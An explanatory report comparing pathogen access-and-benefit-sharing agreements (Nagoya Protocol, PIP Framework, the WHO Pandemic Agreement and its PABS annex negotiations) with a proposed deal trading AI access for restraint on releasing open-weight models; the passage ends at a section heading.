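# Pathogen access and benefit-sharing as a precedent for trading AI access for restraint

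## How states trade pathogens for medicines, and the AI deal compared with it

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is the rule that whoever uses a country's biological material must get that country's permission and share the gains with it. States wrote the rule into international law in 1992 to conserve biodiversity, and later extended it to viruses. Under the resulting deals, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen supplies samples, and the companies and laboratories that use them provide money, vaccines or medicines in return.

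Some researchers have proposed a similar trade for artificial intelligence. In an access-for-restraint deal, an actor would limit what it builds or releases and receive AI benefits in return, such as the use of advanced models or a share of the profits from them. There is a large mismatch in the comparison, because pathogen deals reward a poorer party for sharing, while the AI deal would reward a capable party for not releasing.

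### Why a virus sample is worth trading

When a new virus appears, laboratories need samples to judge how dangerous it is and to develop countermeasures, which are the vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests used against an outbreak. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, gaps in the sharing of samples and late release of genetic data left people unsure where infections came from and whether the available tests could still detect the virus, according to the study *How ownership rights over microorganisms affect infectious disease control and innovation*.

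A laboratory can also read a virus's genetic code and post it online, where anyone can copy and use it without the physical sample. Negotiators call this data digital sequence information (DSI). Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers posted the virus's genome in public databases, and work on countermeasures began before most laboratories had the virus. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, argues that sharing sequences weakens the whole trade, because the existing agreements attach their duties to physical material and a company working from a posted sequence may owe nothing. But Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, note that scientists still need physical samples for most research and development, and that China was not forthcoming with them early in the pandemic.

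Countries with samples to offer often don't make countermeasures. Poorer countries lack the finance and factories, and in an emergency richer states buy up most of the supply. Laboratories nevertheless exchanged samples informally for decades and treated them as a common resource. Indonesia broke with that practice in 2007, when it withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu. Hampton recounts that Indonesia and many other developing states thought it unfair to hand over viruses freely without assured access to the vaccines that companies made from them.

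Indonesia could draw a legal argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* recognises states' sovereign rights over their natural resources and lets national governments decide who may use genetic resources. A user needs the country's prior informed consent, and the two sides must agree on terms, including a fair division of research results and any commercial gains. The negotiators of 1992 hoped that such contracts would give countries a financial reason to conserve their biodiversity. That reasoning doesn't apply to a virus, which people want to eliminate, but Indonesia could still use the sovereign right to refuse access as a bargaining chip.

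Whether states should use pathogen samples as a bargaining chip in this way is contested. Hampton and colleagues, scholars of global health law, argue that scientists' need for samples and poorer countries' need for medicines are two separate problems, and that states starting from scratch would solve them separately. Tying them together gives a country a reason to hold samples back in the hope of better terms. An AI access-for-restraint deal also ties together two aims that governments could pursue separately, spreading the benefits of AI and limiting its dangers. It could similarly give a developer a reason to threaten a release it would not otherwise have planned.

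### The three agreements

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplement to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, sets out procedures for contracts between a country that provides genetic resources and whoever wants to use them. States adopted it on 29 October 2010, and it entered into force on 12 October 2014. The convention's list *Parties to the Nagoya Protocol* has 143 names, including China, India and the European Union, but not the United States, Canada or Russia.

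Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011 to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential and the benefits from them. It replaces country-by-country contracts with a common pool. Countries send viruses to WHO's network of influenza laboratories, and a company or institution outside the network that wants them signs a standard contract, the SMTA2, promising benefits to WHO. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, there are more than 100 of these contracts, and they secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

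The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea from influenza to all pathogens with pandemic potential. Its Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system in outline but leaves the working rules to an annex, which an Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG) of WHO member states is still negotiating. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the member states adopt the annex. WHO explains that the agreement will take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it. The annex was due in May 2026, but that month the member states gave the group another year, as Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. In November they reaffirmed May 2027 as their target, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

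When the agreement passed, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, told the other governments by video that "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025). The United States has since turned to specimen sharing agreements, bilateral contracts under which a country gives it pathogen samples and data. Each contract is signed alongside a health aid deal.

### What an AI deal would exchange

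An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that turn a user's input into an output. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it on their own machines, study it and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, mentions advantages such as adaptation to minority languages and access for researchers who could never afford to train such a model. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

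A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights openly. If a company finds a fault in a closed model, it can patch the model or withdraw it. With open weights, a hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that people download more than 3 million times a month. Short of open release, a developer can restrict a model to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages and watch what happens at each one, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes. A developer can therefore exercise restraint and still share a model, as long as it avoids the irreversible step of releasing the weights openly.

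That step matters to everyone else who has agreed to a limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a regime in which states ban training runs above a certain size and monitor the data centres that could carry them out. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and installations of that size are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few, and the weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the training ban gives no protection against that model, and authorities would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. Barnett judges such a release almost impossible to reverse and concludes that restraint has to be global.

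The argument depends on the model being dangerous. For a model too weak to do much harm, the benefits of open release may well outweigh the risks, so a deal would have to draw a line between weak models and dangerous ones. This is hard to do in advance, because developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

A holdout is an actor whose refusal to join would defeat or weaken an agreement. In the AI case, a single holdout can be enough to do this if it has a dangerous model and is willing to publish it. How many actors could do so depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the gap at less than a year. One refusal probably does less damage in the pathogen case, because viruses cross borders and a laboratory that cannot get samples from one country may get them from another. The exception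 is the first weeks of an outbreak, when only one country has the virus.

Sharing the benefits of AI is meant to make joining a safety agreement worth more than staying out. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that the leading AI states could offer: inputs to AI development, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. It suggests making some of this conditional on taking part in safety agreements, since a country that wants its own AI industry may otherwise see such agreements as an obstacle. If the promise is credible, a lagging state might do better by investing less in AI and taking the shared benefits than by entering a race it would probably lose.

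The deal depends heavily on the providers' promise being credible. Dennis and colleagues warn that the providers could break it, which would leave a country that had planned around the benefits more dependent than before. They also cite models of AI competition in which sharing the technology backfires because it narrows the gap between leader and laggard, tempting the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

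Rewarding restraint differs in practice from rewarding sharing. A country that owes a virus sample meets its obligation when the sample arrives, and the recipient can check it. A developer that owes restraint must keep its weights unpublished indefinitely, and a single lapse or theft ends the arrangement for good. The source of compensation also differs. A vaccine maker earns revenue from a product that the sample helped to create, and can hand over some of the doses. Withholding a model generates no revenue, so the compensation has to come from somewhere else, most likely from competitors' models.

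The two cases look alike in one respect, because a virus sequence and a set of model weights are both digital files, and whoever posts one publicly can no longer bargain over it. But posting a virus sequence helps public health, so a benefit-sharing system has to compensate the country for what it loses by sharing. An access-for-restraint deal would exist to prevent model weights from being posted at all.

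### Four questions for the pathogen record

States have bargained over genetic resources under the 1992 convention for three decades, and seriously over pathogens since Indonesia's refusal in 2007. That experience can inform four questions about an AI deal.

- How long do such deals take? A limit on releases is useful only if it is in force before somebody publishes the model that it was meant to stop.
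- Who has leverage? Sovereignty gives a country the right to refuse, but the refusal only hurts if the other side has nowhere else to go. What a party can get if it makes no deal is its outside option, and a state that can train a strong model itself, or download one, has a good one.
- Do the benefits arrive? Most of what companies have promised under the PIP Framework falls due in an influenza pandemic, at the moment when every government wants the same doses.
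- Do the participants stay in? A country that leaves a pathogen agreement stops sending samples. A developer that leaves an AI agreement can publish its weights the next day.

A precedent is good evidence that something is possible. The PIP Framework shows that drug companies will sign binding supply contracts years before an emergency requires them to deliver. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, calls the framework the world's only functioning global access and benefit-sharing system for public health. Precedents also show what tends to go wrong. If the same problem appears in agreements with different members and different subject matter, it more likely comes from the kind of bargain than from the particular negotiators.

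The record does not give a reliable probability of success. Even if all three agreements had worked perfectly and were independent trials, a true success rate of only 37% would produce three successes out of three about one time in twenty, since 0.37 cubed is roughly 0.05. Similarly, three failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The agreements are also not independent. The PIP Framework borrowed its mechanism from the biodiversity convention, and the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement borrowed theirs from the PIP Framework, a sequence that Hampton and colleagues describe as path dependency. Because the agreements copy one another and involve many of the same governments, they provide less information than three separate experiments would. All three also rewarded sharing rather than restraint.

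## What the agreements promise on paper

An agreement's wording is evidence of what governments were willing to bind themselves to, whatever they did afterwards. In the three pathogen agreements, governments bound themselves mostly to procedures. The commitments to firm quantities fall on companies that sign contracts. In these texts, no government promises to hand over doses from its own supply or to let a company's doses leave the country during an emergency.

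### The Nagoya Protocol: a permit and a contract each time

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, every exchange needs its own permission and its own contract. A company that wants a virus sample from another country asks that country's national focal point, an office that every party must designate, how to apply. A national authority then grants or refuses prior informed consent. Governments may choose not to require consent, but those that require it must publish clear rules and give a written decision within a reasonable time.

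The two sides also negotiate mutually agreed terms, the protocol's name for the contract. The terms must be in writing and may cover payments, patents, transfers to third parties and what happens if academic research turns commercial. The provider country then issues a permit and registers it with an international clearing-house. Once registered, the permit serves as a certificate that the company obtained the sample lawfully.

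The main innovation of the 2010 Nagoya Protocol is that it places duties on the country where genetic resources are used. A provider country has little power over a sample once it has crossed the border, so Article 15 obliges the user's government to make sure that genetic resources used on its territory were acquired under the provider country's rules, and to act against users who broke them. Each party must also set up at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information from users about the source of their material, the provider's consent and the contract. The checkpoint can operate at any stage from early research to commercial sale.

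A government's duty is largely to check that a permit and a contract exist. If the company has both but doesn't pay what it promised, the provider has to sue the company or take it to arbitration. Governments must keep their courts open to such claims and take measures on access to justice and the enforcement of foreign judgments.

The protocol sets no minimum payment or number of doses. Article 5 requires benefits to be shared in a "fair and equitable" way, but "upon mutually agreed terms", so in practice fairness depends on what each provider can negotiate. A country with a rare plant and several interested companies may do well, but a country in the middle of an outbreak has to negotiate quickly, perhaps with a company that could get the same virus from a neighbour.

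Article 8(b) requires a party writing its access rules to "pay due regard" to present or imminent emergencies that threaten human, animal or plant health. The party "may" also take into account the need for fast access to genetic resources and fast sharing of benefits, including affordable treatments for people who need them. Only the duty to pay regard is binding. The clause does not suspend the consent requirement in an emergency, set a deadline for a decision, or entitle anyone to a treatment. A government could comply by creating a 48-hour permit for outbreak samples, and arguably by considering such a permit and rejecting it.

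The negotiators foresaw that case-by-case contracts would sometimes fail. Article 10 requires the parties to consider the need for a global multilateral mechanism to share benefits from resources that cross borders or for which nobody can obtain consent. A virus that has spread to forty countries fits that description fairly well. But the parties have to do no more than consider the mechanism, and its benefits would go to conserving biodiversity, not to medicine. The parties adopted a decision on the need for the mechanism at their first meeting and another on the subject at their third, but they have not turned it into a system for pathogens.

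Article 4 has mattered more for health. It allows states to create specialised access and benefit-sharing agreements. If such an agreement is consistent with the protocol, it replaces the protocol for the states that have joined it, but only for the resource and purpose it covers. This gave governments a legal way to pool viruses without renegotiating the biodiversity treaty.

### The PIP Framework: a common pool with an entry contract

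The resolution in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) adopts the PIP Framework as a recommendation under Article 23 of WHO's constitution, not as a treaty, so its instructions to governments use "should". The binding obligations are in the contracts that WHO signs with companies and institutions.

The framework covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal influenza. When a patient falls ill with one of these viruses, a national influenza centre (a laboratory that the government has designated and WHO recognises) takes a specimen. The country should send material from every such case, as far as feasible, to a more specialised WHO laboratory of its choice. By sending it, the country consents to its onward transfer and use under the framework's standard contracts. The country may also give the virus directly to anyone else, provided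 that WHO's laboratories receive the same material as a priority.

A contract called SMTA1 governs every transfer inside the network. Laboratories accept it automatically when they accept their role. They must record shipments in a tracking system, acknowledge the scientists who supplied the material and try to involve them in research. They also agree that they should not seek patents or other intellectual property rights on the material. The specialised laboratories then prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which are strains adapted for vaccine production, and offer them to all manufacturers without preference.

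For manufacturers outside the network, the contract is the SMTA2. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced
- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
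- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms
- grant such licences free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO.

Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one commitment from a similar list that also includes training and support for laboratories. Universities and other research institutions sign too, but WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that they don't have to offer a benefit.

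Manufacturers can commit to less than the menu's 10% figures. A footnote allows a range of 5–20%, and a vaccine maker could choose the two licensing options and owe WHO no vaccine. Licences might be worth more than doses in the long run if a manufacturer elsewhere can use them, but they wouldn't produce vaccine in the first weeks of a pandemic unless that manufacturer had already built a factory.

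The model contract also leaves many ordinary clauses blank. WHO and the company have to agree on liability, duration, termination, governing law and force majeure, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance. The model does not specify whether an export ban by the company's own government counts as such an event. Disputes that negotiation cannot settle go to binding arbitration, on conditions that the two sides also have to agree on. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years and renegotiates them if circumstances have changed.

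Companies sign the contract because they cannot get the virus without it. A recipient may pass the material only to others who have signed, so the obligation follows the physical sample. This leaves the gap for sequence data that Hampton described, because the framework's definition of biological material covers specimens, virus isolates and certain extracted genetic molecules, but not the information read from them. In 2011 the member states agreed that laboratories should share sequences quickly, noted that some countries considered publication sensitive, and asked WHO's Director-General to look for a solution. In 2019 they closed part of a related gap with an amendment that, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2022), clarified that some indirect uses of the material also require an SMTA2.

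The framework has a separate cash benefit, the Partnership Contribution, which does not depend on a pandemic. Each year, manufacturers that use the laboratory network together owe WHO half of the network's running costs. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the annual total as $28 million, roughly half of the 2010 running costs of about $56.5 million. The framework allows the total to change with the network's costs, but the current figure still matches the 2010 costs.

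WHO identifies potential contributors with an annual questionnaire, and each company's share depends on its nature and capacity. Most of the money goes to preparedness in countries where it is weak, and a smaller part is set aside for pandemic response. The contribution is predictable because negotiators tied it to a known cost instead of annual pledges. But the framework sets no penalty for manufacturers that fail to pay.

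Governments committed themselves to much less. They "should urge" vaccine makers to set aside part of each production cycle for developing countries and to charge poorer countries less. The framework also calls for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for countries with the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic begins. WHO was to build it largely from donations, and if these fell short, the Director-General would explore other financing with the member states. The sanctions apply to laboratories, and the Director-General may consider suspending or revoking a laboratory's place in the network after a serious breach.

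### Article 12: a number in a treaty, with the rules still to come

The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty that member states adopted under Article 19 of WHO's constitution. Article 12 of the adopted text (WHO, 2025) establishes the PABS system for two purposes "on an equal footing": the rapid sharing of pathogen materials and sequence information, and the rapid and fair sharing of the benefits. The PIP Framework used the same phrase in 2011, but the new text adds that all elements of the system must come into operation simultaneously. Countries therefore need not start supplying samples under PABS while the benefits are still being negotiated.

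The central promise is that in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for the pathogen responsible, under a legally binding contract. The target is 20% of the manufacturer's real-time production. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with flexibility based on its nature and capacity. WHO distributes its share to countries according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

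This removes most of the choice that the PIP menu gives manufacturers. A participating manufacturer cannot offer a licence instead of donating doses, and the treaty has no footnote that lowers the donation to 5%. The promise covers treatments and tests as well as vaccines, for any pathogen that the annex defines as having pandemic potential.

The trigger is a pandemic emergency, which is narrowly defined. It is a health emergency of international concern, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. WHO's Director-General makes the determination under the International Health Regulations, the older treaty on disease outbreaks.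 A high risk of meeting any of the first three conditions counts as meeting it, so the Director-General could act before the damage is done.

An emergency of international concern that falls short of these conditions does not trigger the 20%. For such an emergency, Article 12 requires the annex to include "options" for access to medical products under contracts with WHO, but it sets no quantity. The annex must also include provisions on annual payments, for which Article 12 sets no amount, and options for licences, training and research cooperation.

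The treaty leaves some of its most important terms to the annex. A footnote defers the definition of "participating manufacturer", and the main text defers the list of eligible pathogens, the conditions of access and the legal nature of the system. The annex must also address both the traceability of materials and sequences and open access to data. These aims are in tension because it is hard to trace who uses a file that anyone can download anonymously.

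Under Article 31, governments cannot sign the agreement, and so it cannot enter into force, until they agree on the annex on sharing samples and benefits. Their commitments on surveillance, research and supply therefore have to wait as well. In the resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025), the governments urged one another to act voluntarily if a pandemic emergency came first.

Once the PABS annex is in force, a state cannot ratify the treaty without it, because Article 28 of the adopted text makes annexes an integral part of the agreement. States may still enter reservations that are compatible with the agreement's object and purpose. GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis by a coalition that campaigns for global health research, had concluded from an earlier draft that the PABS instrument would bind only parties that specifically accepted it. It pointed to the tobacco treaty, which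 has 183 parties, and its protocol on illicit trade, which has 69.

Enforcement between governments is weak. States in a dispute must seek a settlement through diplomacy, and arbitration requires the written consent of both. The parties are to approve a mechanism to support implementation, but it will be "non-punitive" and can only make non-binding recommendations. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives WHO authority to direct a country's laws or policies. A party can give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in effect for it for two years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later.

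### What a firm making 100 million doses a month would owe

In a hypothetical example, a company produces 100 million doses of a pandemic vaccine every month and has signed a contract at the full 20% target. The example assumes that the annex is in force and that WHO has determined that there is a pandemic emergency.

- It donates at least 10 million doses a month to WHO.
- It reserves another 10 million a month for WHO at affordable prices.
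- It can sell the remaining 80 million to anyone at any price.

Over a year at that rate, the company makes 1.2 billion doses. WHO receives 120 million as a gift and can buy 120 million more. The gift is firm, but the flexibility clause applies to the doses for purchase, so a contract might reserve only 5 million of those a month, bringing WHO's total to 15 million a month.

If the pathogen were an influenza virus and the same company had chosen the donation and the reservation under an SMTA2, WHO would get the same 20 million doses a month at the standard 10% rates, or 10 million at the 5% minimum. If the company had chosen the two licences instead, WHO would get no doses. Under the Nagoya Protocol, the contract between the company and the provider country would set the number.

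Article 12 doesn't specify when the company must deliver the doses. "Real-time production" suggests that WHO gets its share as the doses are made, but the article doesn't specify whether the company has to meet the percentage for every batch, every month or only over the year. If the contract measured it over a year, the company could serve its other customers first and make WHO wait more than nine months, then deliver 240 million doses from the last 2.4 months of production. The words "rapid access" are an argument against such a contract, but they don't set a delivery date.

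The text also leaves the price open, because it does not define "affordable". If a dose cost $4 to make and sold for $20 in rich countries, a manufacturer might call $10 affordable and a health ministry might not. At $10 a dose, the monthly reservation would cost $100 million, and Article 12 does not specify whether WHO or the receiving countries would pay it.

A government could ban vaccine exports and so stop even the doses that a company in its country owes as donations. In Article 14 the parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but they do not promise to let WHO's share through. The annex could still include a stronger rule, because it must provide for implementation in a manner that facilitates exports. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, has published a proposal under which companies would make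 donated products available ex-factory (at the factory gate) "as early as possible". Under those terms, a company could complete its delivery while the doses were still inside the country that had banned their export.

The 20% also applies only to the output of manufacturers that take part, so WHO's share of world supply depends on how much of it they make. If they make 60% of the world's vaccine, WHO can expect 12%, of which only 6% is certain to be free. A firm that doesn't sign has no obligations under Article 12, though the annex or a national law could give it a reason to sign. Denying it samples would be one such reason, but a much weaker one if the firm can work from a public sequence. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects to the EU's proposal on this ground in *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025). It warns that without binding terms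 on every transfer, the system cannot track who uses or sells the results.

The table compares the three agreements as written.

| | Nagoya Protocol | PIP Framework | Pandemic Agreement, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the benefit | The user who signs each contract | Companies that sign an SMTA2; for the annual payment, manufacturers that use the laboratory network | "Participating manufacturers", which the annex has yet to define |
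| What triggers it | Whatever event the contract names | An influenza pandemic for vaccines and antivirals; the calendar for the annual payment | A pandemic emergency, for the 20% target |
| How much the text fixes in advance | Nothing | Two choices from a menu, with vaccine shares of 10% (range 5–20%); half of the network's running costs each year | A target of 20% of real-time production, with at least 10% donated |
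| Who enforces | The user's government checks the permit; courts or arbitrators enforce the contract | Arbitrators enforce the SMTA2; WHO can suspend or expel laboratories | Contracts with WHO, whose dispute rules the annex has yet to settle; diplomacy between states |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 2014 | In operation since 2011 | Not open for signature |

Article 12 sets the most demanding numerical requirement, but nobody owes anything under it yet. The firmest promise in force is therefore a signed SMTA2 in which a vaccine maker has chosen to donate and reserve doses. This promise comes from the only one of the three agreements that isn't a treaty. The governments that adopted it did not have to bind themselves, and they gave WHO a contract to bind companies with.

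### What an AI guarantee would have to specify

A promise of "access to advanced AI" would be far looser than that contract. To be as firm, it would have to specify how much access is due, to what standard of quality, what event triggers it and which company must provide it.

The amount could be a share of the provider's computing capacity, since a fixed number of requests would become less significant as demand grew. The measurement period would matter even more than it does for vaccines, because a late dose is still useful to somebody, while computing time already given to another customer can't be recovered. A company that owed 10% of its capacity averaged over a year could deliver most of it at night or in slack months. The guarantee would therefore have to apply by the hour or the day, including times when the company cannot serve all of its paying customers.

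Quality is easier to define for a vaccine than for an AI model, because a regulator approves a particular vaccine for a particular disease. AI models vary widely in ability, and this year's best may be mediocre next year. A provider could supply the full amount with an old, cheap model and still technically comply. The contract would therefore have to set a standard that changes as models improve, such as the strongest model the company offers any outside customer, at the same speed and within a set number of days of its release.

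A pandemic is a poor model for what should trigger benefits in an AI agreement, because restraint is continuous. A developer's benefits would have to start when its restraint starts and last as long as it does, which is closer to the annual Partnership Contribution than to the dose commitments. Someone would also need the authority to decide that a developer had broken the agreement and should lose its benefits, as WHO's Director-General decides whether a pandemic emergency exists.

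The contract would have to bind the company that controls the model and the servers, and give the beneficiary, or an institution acting for it, the right to take that company to arbitration. The PIP Framework gets companies to sign by offering them a virus they need. Restraint doesn't give the AI company anything it needs in this way, so the company's own government would probably have to require the contract or pay for it. That government could also cut off foreign users. The SMTA2 offers no model for preventing this, because it binds the manufacturer but doesn't stop the state from blocking exports.

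## How long the negotiations took and what held them up

The PIP Framework took four years from the decision to negotiate to an adopted text, and the Nagoya Protocol took more than six. The Pandemic Agreement took about three and a half, but its negotiators reached agreement by leaving the rules on pathogen sharing to an annex. Governments have spent sixteen months on that annex and have given themselves until May 2027 to finish it.

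| | First demand | Mandate to negotiate | Adoption | Entry into force | First working benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol | 1992, with the biodiversity convention | 2004 | October 2010 | October 2014 | No common date, because each contract sets its own |
| PIP Framework | 2007, with Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples | May 2007 | May 2011 | Not a treaty, so it applied from adoption | 2012, when manufacturers' annual payments began |
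| Pandemic Agreement | March 2021, in a joint call by more than 20 national leaders | December 2021 | May 2025 | Waiting for the annex and 60 ratifications | None yet |
| PABS annex | During the talks on the agreement | May 2025, with talks from July 2025 | Due May 2026, now May 2027 | Together with the agreement | None yet |

After 1992, governments relied on national laws and then on voluntary guidelines, and they did not authorise talks on the international regime that became the Nagoya Protocol until 2004. After the protocol was adopted, it took almost four years for enough countries to ratify it. If the Pandemic Agreement's annex is adopted in May 2027 and ratification takes as long, the vaccine commitments would come into force in 2031, more than nine years after the mandate. Governments might move faster after a frightening outbreak.

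Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, call the talks that ended on 20 May 2025 arduous and expect the next round to be difficult too. According to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), the agreement won enough votes only because countries put off its most contentious details. Countries cannot sign the agreement until its annex is finished, a restriction that is uncommon in international law, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026), a periodical of the Geneva Graduate Institute.

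### The annex talks from July 2025 to November 2026

The 47 countries of WHO's African region negotiate together as the Africa Group. In August 2025 they submitted preliminary ideas for the annex in *Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) Instrument* (2025). By December they had joined with the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing countries that include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. Together, more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts and asked to start negotiating them. In *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) of Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side, put these states' share of the world's population at 75%. The working group discussed standard contracts in July 2026, using drafts by WHO's staff.

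By then the group had missed its deadline. Its sixth meeting ended on 1 May 2026 with a request for more time, though WHO (2026) reported real progress. On 22 May the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year. It allowed for a special session in late 2026 if negotiators finished early, but Buder reports that few of them expected to. The assembly also told the group to develop legally binding contracts between manufacturers and WHO, which Buder reads as leaving less room for voluntary promises. The developing countries therefore gained something from the extension, although the terms of the contracts were still undecided.

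The two sides began comparing complete designs only after the deadline had passed. In Health Policy Watch's *Developed Countries Propose Hybrid Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks*, the Pakistani negotiator Adeel Mumtaz Khokhar complains of hearing rumours about a hybrid system through two formal meetings before anyone presented it. At the seventh meeting, from 6 to 17 July 2026, Spain presented that hybrid model for the European Union, and South Africa presented a federated model for the Africa Group. WHO's secretariat offered a third design meant to combine everyone's ideas, but Shashikant and Ramakrishnan found delegates on both sides who thought it misrepresented them. When the meeting ended, no design had been chosen.

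The eighth meeting, from 14 to 18 September, dealt with narrower questions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates were beginning to agree on what happens after a country detects a dangerous pathogen. The country would identify it, assess the risk and notify WHO, then make samples and sequences available through designated laboratories and databases, each with a permanent identifier. But delegates did not agree that countries would have a legal duty to do any of this.

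The countries also disagreed about how soon to report a pathogen. A group of mostly developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying one. The EU worried that a government might find a dangerous virus and not report it because nobody was ill yet. Other countries replied that a virus from a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people, and they wanted to assess the risk before notifying anyone.

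Delegates also spent time debating whether the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential should say "including" or "comprised of" certain categories. Most developed countries preferred "including", which leaves the definition open. Many developing countries wanted a closed definition, so that each country would know what it had to share and what it could expect in return.

Negotiators also disagreed about diseases that cause an international emergency but not a pandemic. Some developed countries wanted access to those pathogens without promising medical products during such emergencies. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that without access contracts and early benefits, countries like theirs would accept no duty to share pathogens. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reported limited acceptance, particularly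 by the EU, of structured benefit-sharing in these lesser emergencies.

After informal meetings in October, the ninth meeting ran from 2 to 13 November. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, was joining the group's leadership. The Africa Group asked to discuss its federated model again, and WHO's Director-General urged negotiators to separate the essential from the desirable. The meeting ended without a finished annex, though WHO announced further progress and a renewed commitment to finishing by May 2027.

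That date coincides with WHO's choice of a new leader in May 2027. Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, describes delegates discussing candidates in the corridors between closed sessions on the legal text. The annex negotiators also face the question of sequence data, which Bagley (2022), in *"Just" Sharing*, showed was blocking talks under several treaties at once.

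### The federated and hybrid models

Both designs include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, databases that WHO recognises, binding contracts with manufacturers, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to the sequences read from it. They differ in how much control they leave to the country that supplied the virus.

In *The Federated Model* (2026), a national laboratory sends a sample to a specialised laboratory, which must accept a transfer contract before shipment. The sequence then goes into a database, called a node, that the provider country chooses. Scientists anywhere can register once with a central WHO catalogue and send an analysis to run on the node's computers. The node returns the results without releasing the raw sequence. Manufacturers must also sign a contract with WHO to set aside 10% of their production as a donation and another 10% for sale at cost. Specifying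 "at cost" would settle a question that Article 12 leaves open with the phrase "affordable prices".

In an emergency, the federated model would speed up approvals but would not allow downloads. The Africa Group argues that the system would still be fast enough, because a European genomic data network spanning 22 countries answers similar queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) starts from the premise that countries can also share viruses outside WHO's system. A country that shares through the system chooses among three routes, which the EU labels like traffic lights:

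- Green: the recipient signs a shipping agreement on matters such as biosafety, with no benefit-sharing condition.
- Orange: the recipient gets the material after committing to sign a benefit-sharing contract.
- Red: the recipient must sign the benefit-sharing contract first.

The same three options apply to sequences. Some recognised databases would require registration, and others would let anonymous users click to accept terms of use. Participating manufacturers would have binding obligations in a pandemic and in lesser international emergencies.

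| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data sit | In a recognised database that the provider country chooses | In a range of databases recognised by WHO |
| Who must register | Every user | Users of databases that require it |
| Can users download raw data? | No, even in an emergency | Yes, from open databases |
| When benefit-sharing obligations begin | Before access, for manufacturers | Before access, later or not at all, depending on the provider's choice |
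| Sharing outside the system | African countries want all sharing to go through WHO | Countries remain free to do it |

The two camps also disagree about what the annex should contain. The developing countries want complete standard contracts. The alternative, Buder explains, is a set of binding minimum requirements that WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer later. The EU and other industrialised countries object to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest research, regardless of who the user is or whether a product follows.

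### Why the EU wants more than one route

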